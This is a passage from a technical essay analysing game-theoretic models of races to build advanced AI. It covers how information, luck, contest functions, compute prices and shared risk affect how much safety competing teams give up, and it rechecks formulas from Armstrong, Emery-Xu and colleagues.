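With private information, a winner skimps on safety only if its capability is below en − e + 1, which requires every team's capability to be below that level. The probability of this is proportional to 1/μ for any one team, so it is proportional to 1/μⁿ for all n teams. With public information, a winner skimps only if the runner-up's capability is within e of its own. This can happen even when the winner is very capable, and its probability falls roughly as 1/μ however many other teams there are.

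The number of teams matters in different ways for the same reason. These are the disaster risks at an enmity of 1 and μ = 10:

| Teams | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 38% |

With public information, every extra team makes a close finish more likely. With private information, an extra team has two opposing effects on safety. Each team devotes a smaller share of its capability to safety, just as bidders make less profit in a crowded auction, but the best team is likely to be more capable when there are more teams.

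With two teams, the winner skimps on safety if both capabilities are below 2. That happens in 4% of races, where the average risk is one in three. With five teams, the threshold rises to 5, but all five are below it in only 3% of races, where the average risk is one in six. With ten teams, the threshold reaches the top of the range, so even the most capable teams skimp a little. Adding teams therefore reduces the risk only when μ is large compared with the number of teams. At μ = 1, adding teams increases the risk in both columns.

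Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams. They say splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities. Their comparison holds μ fixed, but a real merger might produce a team far stronger than either original team, which would give it a longer lead.

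When information is public, the effect of adding teams also depends on the assumption that capabilities are uniformly distributed. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, the best team's average lead over the second best is the same for any number of teams, and the risk does not change as teams join. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the average lead grows as teams join, so extra teams can make even a race with public information safer.

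### Information as a hazard

With no information, two teams at an enmity of 1 face a disaster risk of 50% at μ = 1 and none at μ = 2 or μ = 4. These risks are lower than when teams know their own capability or each other's. Armstrong and colleagues find that this always holds in their model, and they call it an information hazard.

The term comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), where it means a risk that arises from spreading true information. One type, the "unveiling hazard", fits the race closely. It arises when an arrangement works only while nobody knows how they personally will fare. People who don't know whether they will fall ill are willing to share the cost through insurance, but the healthy would leave if everyone knew in advance. Bostrom notes that a market can collapse in this way even when all sides learn the same thing. In the race, teams all choose the same safety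 level when they know nothing about capability, but those in a weak or threatened position choose a lower level once they know more.

Private information raises the average risk even though strong teams use it to be more careful. Their extra caution is part of the reason, because it brings teams' scores closer together. With two teams and an enmity of 1, every team gives up half its capability for safety, so scores cover a range only half as wide as capabilities do. This makes a small cut in safety twice as likely to change the winner. If scores were as spread out as capabilities, the same trade-off would give each team a safety level equal to its capability. At μ = 1 the risk would then be 33%, well below the 50% for teams with no information. The narrower range of scores raises it to 67%.

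Like the effect of extra teams, the advantage of ignorance depends on how capabilities are distributed. Suppose again that the distribution has a heavy tail, with a minimum of 0.4 and a chance of (0.4/c)² of exceeding any higher value c. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information choose a safety level of 0.25, so the disaster risk is 75%. With public information, the risk is only 66%. Most teams in this distribution are near the bottom, where near-ties are common, so a team with no information about capabilities has to allow for a close race. With public information, an exceptionally capable team knows that it has a long lead. If capabilities in early AI research have a heavy tail, as seemed plausible in the last section, the curse of information may not apply there.

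Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about what teams know, but they suggest encouraging teams to share information when both μ and enmity are low, and to keep it to themselves when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that luck can change which of the two settings is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States raced to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible openness might have prevented the race. Their example of openness doing harm is Sputnik, the first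 satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in full view in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, sped up a programme that it had given low priority and launched its own satellite four months later.

These cases show that what a country believes about its rival can start a race, but they are weak evidence for the equilibria above. In the model, teams with private information know how capabilities are distributed and draw correct conclusions from it, while the Air Force was wrong. The clearest change in both cases was also in how much the United States spent and how fast it moved, whereas the model is about precautions.

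The formulas leave out two other uses of information. A developer that learns how close it is to a very powerful AI may take the danger more seriously, whereas in the model every team understands the danger from the start. In a race that lasts for years, teams can also react to what they see, so how much transparency helps may depend on whether the rivals trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms advancing a dangerous technology, finds that transparency and trust make each other more useful in some conditions, while in others one can replace the other.

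## Adding luck to who wins

So far, the team with the highest score has been certain to win. When two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, an enmity of 1 and public information, their average disaster risk is 67%. In a version of this race with luck, the two teams are instead equally capable, and each receives a random bonus between 0 and 1 to its score after choosing its safety level.

The bonuses vary as much as the capabilities did, so the winning margins would be just as wide at equal safety levels. But the teams now choose their safety levels before anyone knows who is ahead. Teams that know nobody's capability face the same decision, so Armstrong and colleagues' formula for that case applies here too. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the disaster risk falls to 50%. If the capabilities and bonuses range from 0 to 2, replacing differences in capability with bonuses lowers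 the risk from 42% to zero.

Luck makes this race safer because it keeps teams from knowing in advance that the finish will be close. Teams that can see their capabilities are nearly equal keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other, until they have almost none left. If the narrow margin comes from chance instead, they learn of it too late to cut precautions in response.

### A race with both capability and luck

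That swap removes every difference in ability, which is unrealistic. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager keep the differences and add luck. In an early draft of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), they object that in the original model even the tiniest advantage in score guarantees a win, and that with public information everybody knows who has that advantage. They expect real progress in AI to depend partly on decisions whose results nobody can fully predict, such as whether to invest in computing power or in new algorithms.

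The extended model adds a random luck term to each team's score after the teams have chosen their safety levels. The terms follow a distribution that leads to the logistic formula from the first section, with decisiveness m. The difference between two teams' luck has a standard deviation of about 1.8/m, which is 0.09 at m = 20 and 0.9 at m = 2. A difference of 0.9 is nearly as much as a team can gain by dropping every precaution. As m grows without limit, the luck terms shrink to zero and the model becomes the original one.

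Luck makes skimping on safety less rewarding. Roussel and colleagues use the same formula for two states, with uncertainty σ = 1/m. In their model, a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which adds 0.15/σ to the logarithm of its odds of beating a rival that has paused. Racing therefore multiplies the state's odds of winning by 4.5 when σ = 0.1, but by only 1.16 when σ = 1.

For two teams with no information, Emery-Xu and colleagues find a safety level of

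s = μ/(2eq)

up to a maximum of 1. The new quantity, q, depends on luck. Take a random capability between 0 and μ and add the difference between two teams' luck. The chance that the result still lies between 0 and μ is q. Without luck q is 1, and the formula is the original one for two teams. With luck, some results fall outside the range, so close finishes are rarer and a small safety cut changes the winner less often.

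For example, when enmity and μ are both 1 and m = 4, q is 66% and the teams choose a safety level of 0.75, which gives a 25% risk of disaster. The risk rises to 42% at m = 10, 46% at m = 20 and 50% without luck. When m is below about 2.4, both teams take full precautions.

### Two ways for capability to matter more

We can now make ability more important by raising either μ or m, but the two changes move the risk in opposite directions. The first race in this table has μ = 1 and m = 4, and each of the others doubles one of these values. In every race, enmity is 1 and the teams have no information.

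| Capability range (μ) | Decisiveness (m) | Chance that the abler team wins | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 85% | 0% |
| 1 | 8 | 85% | 40% |

Doubling μ and doubling m raise the more capable team's odds of winning by the same amount. Both teams choose the same safety level, so their scores differ only because their capabilities do, and the effect of that difference on the odds depends only on m times μ. Doubling m, unlike doubling μ, also increases how much a team improves its odds by skimping on safety.

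We can't tell whether a race is safe just from knowing that the best team usually wins. The best team may win because the teams differ greatly in ability, in which case skimping on safety is unlikely to change the result. But it may also win because the outcome follows the scores closely, and then skimping is a reliable way to get ahead.

Emery and colleagues apply this to AI. Their draft suggests that the unpredictability of sudden jumps in AI progress, which had worried Bostrom, might make a race safer because teams would take fewer risks. They acknowledge that safety research may be just as unpredictable, which would weaken the argument. In the model, every team knows exactly how safe its AI will be.

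### When both teams know the gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues state that with no information or private information, a more decisive race is always more dangerous, unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is infinite than when it is close to zero, and it need not keep rising in between.

Two examples show why. Suppose a team has a probability P of winning. Under the logistic formula, cutting its safety level by a small amount, d, raises this probability by d·m·P(1 − P). At an enmity of 1, winning is worth s and losing is worth nothing, so the benefit is d·m·P(1 − P)·s. The cost is d·P, because the team's victory is now less likely to be safe. When the two are equal,

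s = 1/(m(1 − P))

up to a maximum of 1. A team that is likely to win is safer because it has more to lose from an unsafe victory and less to gain in its chance of winning.

In the first example the teams have the same capability and know it. Each wins half the time, so each chooses a safety level of 2/m. The disaster risk is zero when m is 2 or less, 50% at m = 4, 80% at m = 10 and 90% at m = 20. Without luck the teams would take no precautions and a disaster would be certain, so any amount of luck makes this race safer.

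The teams choose their safety levels based on what they believe the decisiveness to be. If these two teams think that m is 10 when it is really 4, they choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the risk is 80% instead of 50%. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast and certain progress can add to the danger in this way.

In the second example, one team leads by 0.5, and again both teams know this. The disaster risk now includes the possibility that either team wins.

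| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety level | Rival's safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 0.72 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 20 | 89% | 0.45 | 0.06 | 59% |
| 50 | 96% | 0.46 | 0.02 | 56% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

The risk peaks at about 60% near m = 15 and then falls, so a race with a little luck is more dangerous than one with none.

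Part of the reason is that the rival can now win. Without luck it always loses, so its recklessness is harmless. At m = 20 it wins 11% of the time, and since its safety level is only 0.06, nearly all of those wins end in disaster. They account for about 10 percentage points of the risk.

The leader also becomes a little less safe. Without luck, it can use its whole lead on safety and still be sure of winning, because its rival cannot profitably overtake it. With luck, doing so would give it only about an even chance of winning. The leader therefore gives up some safety to keep part of its lead, and at m = 20 its safety level is 0.45 instead of 0.50.

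When luck plays a larger part, its main effect is to weaken the reward for skimping on safety. A margin in score no longer raises the chance of winning by much, so the leader stops sacrificing safety for one. The rival also becomes more careful, because it now wins often enough to care how safe its AI is. At m = 4 the rival wins 35% of the time, but the overall risk is well below what it would be without luck.

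The harm from luck is clearer when the leader is further ahead. Without luck, a team that leads by 1 takes full precautions at any enmity, so the risk is zero. At an enmity of 1, luck raises the risk to 14% at m = 20 and 18% at m = 10. The risk is still 15% at m = 4, where the leader takes full precautions but its rival sometimes wins.

Whether luck helps on average depends on how common long leads are. In the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the average risk with public information rises sharply with m, then falls slightly once m passes 20. These simulations use an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, so many races are close. The fall is clearer with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 4. The risk is then about 18% at m = 4, 26% at m = 10 and m = 20, and 23% without luck.

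### Private or public information

Without luck, public information is more dangerous than private information when enmity and μ are high. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that luck can reverse this. In their simulation, public information is riskier than private when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. They recommend openness about capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of research, and say secrecy is safer once the race has become decisive.

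Their explanation is that teams respond to luck faster when information is public. With public information, races are most dangerous when the teams are nearly equal. Even a little luck then greatly reduces the benefit of a small cut in safety, so both teams soon become more careful. With private information, a team doesn't know whether its race is close. A weak team keeps skimping on safety in case its rival is only slightly ahead, so Emery-Xu and colleagues expect safety to improve more slowly as m falls.

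The argument is plausible, but the calculation behind it has a problem. For private information they give the safety level of a team with capability x as

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ

up to a maximum of 1. The integral runs over all values of c below x, and F(c) is the chance that a random capability plus the difference in luck is below c. Without luck this gives the original rule for two teams, x/(e + 1).

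We can test the private-information formula by setting μ close to zero. All teams then have almost the same capability, so the three information settings should give the same result. At an enmity of 1, that result is a safety level of 2/m. The no-information formula gives exactly 2/m, but the private-information formula gives 2 ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m, which is nearly a third too low.

The error seems to come from treating luck like capability. A team with private information gives up part of its capability for safety, so differences in capability produce smaller differences in score. Luck is added after the team has chosen its safety level, so it affects the score in full. The proof in the 2022 draft scales down luck along with capability, which understates the effect of luck and overstates the reward for skimping on safety.

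The draft also reports the winner's average safety level at m = 4 and m = 7, so we can see how much the error matters. It lists the enmity for these numbers as 0.2, but they fit the 0.9 in its graph. The table converts the safety levels into disaster risks and adds a new numerical solution for private information, in which luck counts fully toward the score.

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, recalculated | Public |
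|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the published formula, private information is riskier than public information at m = 4 and safer at m = 7, consistent with the crossing at m = 6. In the recalculation, private information is safer at both values, so luck does not reverse the order here.

The same order can be derived algebraically when luck is large compared with the differences in capability. At an enmity of 1 and with m above 2, the winner's average safety level exceeds 2/m by about mμ²/12 with no information, mμ²/32 with private information and mμ²/54 with public information. One likely reason is that luck lets trailing teams win some races, and a team that can see it is behind takes fewer precautions than one that doesn't know whether its rival is weak.

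Other conclusions that rest on the private formula hold up better. In the recalculation, the risk with private information still rises with m and is still higher than with no information. Emery and colleagues had also claimed, from graphs for a few values of enmity and μ, that no information is at least as safe as public information. The published paper makes the formal claim only for the comparison with private information.

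The misprint mentioned in the last section is in the published condition for when public information becomes riskier without luck. If we compare the two 2013 risk formulas for two teams and a μ of at least e + 1, the terms in μ³ and μ² cancel, and public information is riskier when

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e)

Emery-Xu and colleagues print (e + 1)³ where the condition should have (e + 1)². For enmities up to about 0.62, the corrected condition gives the μ at which the order switches. At higher enmities, the order switches at a μ below e + 1, where a different formula gives the private risk.

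At an enmity of 0.9, the safer information setting switches at almost exactly μ = 1.44, the value used in the simulation. Without luck, the disaster risk at that value is 49.47% with private information and 49.48% with public information. Because the risks are nearly equal before luck is added, a small error in either curve could determine which setting looks safer in the simulation. The printed condition would put the switch at μ = 2.84, which would make private information clearly riskier at μ = 1.44 without luck.

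These results do not show that secrecy is always better. Public information can be safer at lower levels of enmity, even in the original model, and openness may help teams reach agreements. But the simulation does not support using a race's uncertainty as a reason for openness.

### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in open journals. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible and could forecast how long building one would take. The United States then expanded the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944. In 1945 it went ahead with the first nuclear test, although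 the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

This sequence fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. The war had spread, which raised the stakes of losing. Governments had also learned that the bomb could be built, which made the effort more worthwhile however much luck affected who finished first. Publishing results mainly helps rivals, so it is not a safety precaution in the model's sense. The physicists calculated whether the atmosphere could ignite and found it very unlikely, so they did not simply ignore the danger.

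It is also unclear whether the early uncertainty made the race less decisive. The amount of uranium needed was the same for every country, so if it had turned out to be 44 tons, the bomb would have been harder for all of them to build. As we saw with teams that have no information, uncertainty that affects everyone equally does not make a close finish less likely. Low decisiveness requires luck that can put one country's programme ahead of another's, such as a lucky choice between two ways of enriching uranium.

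Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's account, in which the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. This suggests that the race alone doesn't explain the project's risks, because in the model a team takes full precautions once its only close rival has dropped out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with four cases, sorted by whether capabilities were private or public and whether the gap with a capable leader was small or large. They rate the risk as high for the missile race (private, large gap) and the space race (public, small gap), and low for South Africa's secret nuclear programme (private, small gap) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (public, large gap).

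There is only one case in each category, and some are hard to place. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its secrecy may well have kept other countries from responding. But it was far behind the United States and the Soviet Union, so it is odd to call its gap with a capable leader small. The treaty is a better example of countries that know they are behind and stay out. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not risk a race. However, treaty members also receive civilian nuclear technology and may face retaliation if they build weapons. The model includes neither incentive, and its teams cannot stay out.

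The missile race shows how easily the same theory can fit different histories. In an August 2023 version of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so developed their missiles more slowly. In the published version, they wrote that the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, hoping the United States would think it was far behind and give up. The missile counts of 1961 showed that the United States was in fact well ahead.

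A real test would need an estimate of decisiveness that is independent of the competitors' behavior. For example, researchers could measure how often the competitor with more money, staff and experience came first in many past technology races. They would also need records of the precautions each competitor took, including those that lost, because the model's predictions about luck depend on how reckless the likely losers are.

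## Contests decided by ratios instead of differences

In the races so far, a team's chance of winning has depended on how many points of score separate it from its rivals. The most common rule in economic models of contests uses proportions instead. It comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying. If two competitors have performances P₁ and P₂, the odds that the first one wins are

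(P₁/P₂)^r

The exponent r measures how decisive the contest is, as m does in the logistic form.

The table shows the stronger competitor's chance of winning under each rule.

| Performances | Ratio form, r = 1 | Difference form, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 4 and 2 (both doubled) | 67% | 88% |
| 12 and 11 (both raised by 10) | 52% | 73% |

In the ratio form, doubling both performances leaves the odds unchanged, but adding the same amount to both changes them. The reverse is true in the difference form. This matters for the race model because raising μ multiplies every team's capability by the same factor.

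### Hirshleifer's comparison

Hirshleifer wrote his 1989 paper because economists had studied Tullock's ratio form and ignored the difference form. He thought the ratio form had unreasonable consequences in some conflicts. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose if its opponent commits anything. Under the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize, as a country that surrenders may keep part of what it had.

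The forms also differ in when extra effort most improves the chance of winning. In battle, Hirshleifer argued, the largest gain comes when an army goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form has this property. In the ratio form with r = 3, extra force starts to add less to an army's chance of winning once the army is 79% as large as its opponent, when that chance is only one in three.

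Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form was that it rules out peace. If neither side makes any effort, they share the prize equally, but the smallest effort by one side raises its share from 50% to 100%. In the difference form, the smallest effort gains very little. In one of his examples, two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and neither can gain by spending anything while the other spends nothing. In another, one side values the prize four times as much as the other does. It spends about 66 and has a 93% chance of winning, while its opponent spends nothing and has a 7% chance.

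Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and winners who tire. Neither description obviously fits AI developers, so the race is worth examining under the ratio form as well.

### The race in ratio form

Suppose full safety costs a team a fixed share of its performance, λ, instead of one point of score. A team with capability c and safety level s then has a performance of

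c(1 − λs)

At λ = 0.2, a fully safe team performs 20% worse than it would with no precautions. The payoffs are the same as before, and the odds of one team winning rather than another are the ratio of their performances raised to the power r.

Take n equally capable teams that know they are equal, all with safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, d, its performance rises by the fraction λd/(1 − λs), and its odds against each rival rise by r times that fraction. Its chance of winning was 1/n, and it goes up by

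(1/n) × ((n − 1)/n) × r × λd/(1 − λs)

Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so multiplying this increase by s·e gives the benefit of the cut. The cost is d/n, as it was with no information. Setting the two equal gives

1 − λs = λs·r·e·(n − 1)/n

and therefore

s = 1/(λ(1 + r·e·(n − 1)/n))

up to a maximum of 1. Large changes don't pay either, because a team's expected payoff has a single peak when its rivals keep to this level. For two teams with an enmity of 1:

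| Cost of full safety (λ) | Exponent (r) | Safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2/3 | 33% |

Adding teams makes this race more dangerous, but the effect is limited. At λ = 1 and r = 4, the safety level is 0.33 with two teams and 0.24 with five, and it never falls below 0.2 however many join.

The formula also shows when Hirshleifer's objection applies. "Peace" in the race means that every team is fully safe. If λ = 1, a fully safe team has no performance, so a slightly less safe rival is certain to beat it, and peace is impossible. If full safety removes only part of a team's performance, giving up a little safety barely improves a rival's chance of winning. At λ = 0.5, two equal teams with an enmity of 1 both stay fully safe as long as r is no more than 2.

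### What happens to μ

When luck plays a part in the original race, raising μ multiplies every team's capability, reduces the share of performance lost to safety, and makes the most capable team more likely to win. The ratio form lets us change these three effects separately.

Multiplying every capability by the same factor has no effect on safety, since c does not appear in the formula for s. This is also true of unequal teams. Suppose that luck plays no part, enmity is 1 and each team knows the other's capability. The leader has to perform at least as well as a rival that takes no precautions, so its safety level is its lead, as a share of its own capability, divided by λ. Team A, with a capability of 1.2, leads team B, with 0.9, by 25%. At λ = 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.25, and it would choose the same level if the capabilities were 12 and 9. In the original model, A would be fully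 safe in the second case because it would lead by 3 points.

We can average over capabilities drawn evenly between 0 and μ, as Armstrong and colleagues did. The weaker team's capability, as a fraction of the stronger team's, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 whatever μ is, so the disaster risk in the ratio form does not depend on μ. It is λ/2, which is 50% at λ = 1 and 25% at λ = 0.5. In the original model, the risk under the same conditions fell from 67% to 23% as μ rose from 1 to 4.

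Lowering λ does reduce the risk, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. The intuition that Armstrong and colleagues offered therefore still holds, but as a claim about how much of an advantage a team gives up to be safe. Bova and colleagues came close to this reading when they interpreted μ as the difficulty of building AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe.

Raising r makes the better performer more likely to win, and among equal teams it always makes the race more dangerous. Like m, r has a more complicated effect when one team is known to be ahead. If one of two teams is twice as capable as the other, and λ and enmity are both 1, the disaster risk rises from 32% at r = 1 to 56% at r = 4 and 59% at r = 8, but is 50% without luck.

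When ratios decide the contest, a general advance that adds the same amount to everyone's capability is dangerous, though it made no difference in the original model. If A and B both gain 3 points, A's lead shrinks from 25% to 7% of its capability. Without luck and at λ = 1, A's safety level falls from 0.25 to 0.07.

### Unequal teams

With two teams and an enmity of 1, the same balance of cost and benefit gives each team a safety level of

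s = 1/(λ(1 + r(1 − p)))

up to a maximum of 1, where p is that team's own chance of winning. The leader has the larger p, so it is the safer of the two unless both are already fully safe. The table uses λ = 1 and r = 4.

| Leader's capability as a multiple of its rival's | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety level | Rival's safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |
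| 2 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.22 | 38% |

The weaker side in Hirshleifer's second example stopped competing, whereas the weaker team in this model competes harder. His contestants use up their effort whether they win or lose, which discourages a side that will probably lose. But a team that skimps on safety and loses is no worse off for having skimped.

A wider proportional gap between the teams lowers the risk, while a higher r usually raises it, much as μ and m had opposite effects in the logistic race. Halving λ lowers the risk more than either change in the gap. With one team twice as capable as the other and r still at 4, the risk at λ = 0.5 is only 12%, because the leader takes full precautions and all the risk comes from its rival.

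### Compute prices and the safety tax

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, used a ratio-form contest to study whether cheaper computing power, or compute, would make AI development safer. In their model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is the ratio form with r = 1. Two of them had used the difference form in their work on information.

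A developer that spends X units of compute on performance gets performance proportional to X^β, in line with the power laws found in experiments on neural networks. The exponent on performance is fixed, but the odds between two otherwise identical developers still depend on β, because they equal the ratio of the compute they spend on performance, raised to the power β.

Developers also buy compute for safety. The odds that a developer's AI causes no disaster are proportional to

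(safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ

Jensen and colleagues treat θ as a measure of the "safety tax", Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of an AI system that shares human values compared with one that does not. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make an AI safe as its performance improves, whereas λ measures how much precautions slow a team down.

They find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and every developer uses four times as much compute for both safety and performance. Performance doubles. The extra safety compute doubles the odds of a safe outcome, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. Overall, the odds halve at θ = 2 and rise by 41% at θ = 0.5.

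This result depends on the contest function. In a ratio-form contest, a 1% improvement in performance raises a developer's odds by the same proportion whether everyone's performance is high or low, so cheaper compute alone does not make the contest more sensitive to effort. If the odds depended on the absolute gap in performance, a 1% improvement would raise them more once everyone had more compute, and cheap compute would intensify the race even if safety kept pace.

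A large enough subsidy to one developer pushes the probability of a safe outcome towards 1. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. This resembles the bottom row of the last table, where a team that is far ahead can be careful. A small subsidy can lower the probability of a safe outcome when θ is high, because the developer's performance grows faster than its ability to make the AI safe. Jensen and colleagues add that even a large subsidy might not work if developers value better performance for its own sake, since the developer would then have a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals had fallen behind.

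These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, and Jensen and colleagues state that they are not proofs. The model also cannot isolate the effect of luck on safety, because a higher β makes the contest more sensitive to compute but also raises performance, which makes safety harder to achieve.

### Which form suits AI development

Jia and colleagues point out that taking logarithms turns a contest decided by ratios into one decided by differences, since the logarithm of a ratio of performances is the difference between their logarithms. In practice, the choice between the two forms depends on whether precautions reduce an AI developer's progress by a fixed amount or by a fixed proportion.

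A proportion seems more realistic for work that continues throughout development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Halving the share for capability research cuts the pace of progress to 71% of its previous level, however much compute the laboratory has. Real commitments and proposals also take this form. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, and a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

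If a laboratory moved a third of its research compute to safety, its research would slow by about 18% under Gan's assumption about pace. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for full safety, but if it were, λ would be about 0.18, and two equal teams with an enmity of 1 would take full precautions unless r was above about 9. The slowdown could be smaller still, since Gan notes that a laboratory can take the compute from serving customers without delaying its research.

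Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk.

If every developer became ten times as capable and full safety still took one point off a developer's score, the original model's difference form would make the race much safer just because the numbers were larger. That would be reasonable if the same precautions worked for every AI, but more capable systems probably need more testing and safety research.

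Research contests provide another reason to prefer ratios. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms run separate experiments and the firm with the best idea wins. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the experiments, which is the ratio form with r = 1. This model fits an early search for ideas better than it fits scaling up a known method, where results are more predictable and r is probably higher.

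Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the difference form because the size of the gap between competitors matters in a technology race. They cite scientists on the Manhattan Project and in the Soviet biological weapons programme, who favoured speed over safety partly because they feared a rival would catch up. But the gap also matters in the ratio form, which measures it as a percentage, so these examples don't favour either form.

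The difference form is more natural when competitors are separated by time. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's technology level is the time it has spent developing, and one example divides the prize according to the difference between levels. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the two approaches. Laboratories choose shares of compute, but their odds depend on how many months apart they finish. A fixed period of testing before release also fits the difference form. Three months of tests lengthen an 18-month project by a sixth and a five-year project by a twentieth, but rivals gain three months in either case.

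## When losers also bear the cost

In the races modelled so far, a losing team never finishes its AI, so its skimping on safety harms neither the public nor the team itself. That is why a team that is behind has little to lose by being reckless. But a real team may have an accident while it is still testing its AI, and the accident could hurt the public, the team or both.

### When a loser's AI can also cause a disaster

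Competitors often test a new technology several times before anyone succeeds. In the space race, an American satellite test failed in December 1957, shortly before the first American success. If every test carries some risk, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore extend their two-team model by making the chance of avoiding a disaster a weighted average:

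γ·(winner's safety level) + (1 − γ)·(loser's safety level)

The weight γ runs from 0.5, where both teams matter equally, to 1, which is the original model.

With no information, the extension multiplies the safety level in the earlier formula by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), with the result again capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, this factor is γ. The table applies the formula with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the values from Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations.

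| Winner's weight (γ) | Disaster risk at m = 5 | Disaster risk at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 51% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the rise as a public-good effect, in which people provide too little of something when others enjoy much of the benefit. Each team wins half the time, so its safety level has an average weight of one half whatever γ is, and its precautions prevent as many disasters as before. But when γ is lower, more of those disasters would have happened in races the team lost. At an enmity of 1, a team has no reason to prevent a disaster after losing, because a disaster is no worse for it than its rival's safe victory.

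They compare this with air pollution. Since 1985 countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions, and a country keeps more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate races with public information at m = 5 and m = 10. At both values, the disaster risk rises steadily as the loser's weight grows. This is partly because of the public-good effect and partly because the loser is usually the less capable team, which tends to take fewer precautions. They also find that enmity does more harm in these races. When the teams share the burden of safety almost equally, a race can become extremely dangerous even at fairly low enmity.

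A wider capability range still makes the race safer, but the range must be larger to have the same effect. Without luck, two teams with no information and an enmity of 1 take full precautions once the range, μ, reaches 2. If the loser matters as much as the winner, they do so only once it reaches 4.

With private information, an enmity of 1 and no luck, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of γx/(1 + γ). Team A, with a capability of 1.2, lowers its safety level from 0.6 to 0.4 when γ falls from 1 to 0.5. At μ = 1, the average disaster risk rises from 67% to 83%.

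At low enmity, a larger role for the loser can prevent a race from starting, so Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it makes the race more dangerous whatever the teams know. In the earlier example of a race with private information, an enmity of 0.01 and μ = 1, safety cuts by the weakest teams spread to all the others and the disaster risk reached 34%.

If the loser's safety level has a weight of just 2%, full safety is an equilibrium. When everyone else is fully safe, a team with almost no capability gains about 0.01 per point of safety it gives up, because it becomes slightly more likely to win. But it loses about 0.02 per point, because its AI might cause a disaster after it has lost. It therefore keeps its precautions, so stronger teams have no safety cuts to respond to.

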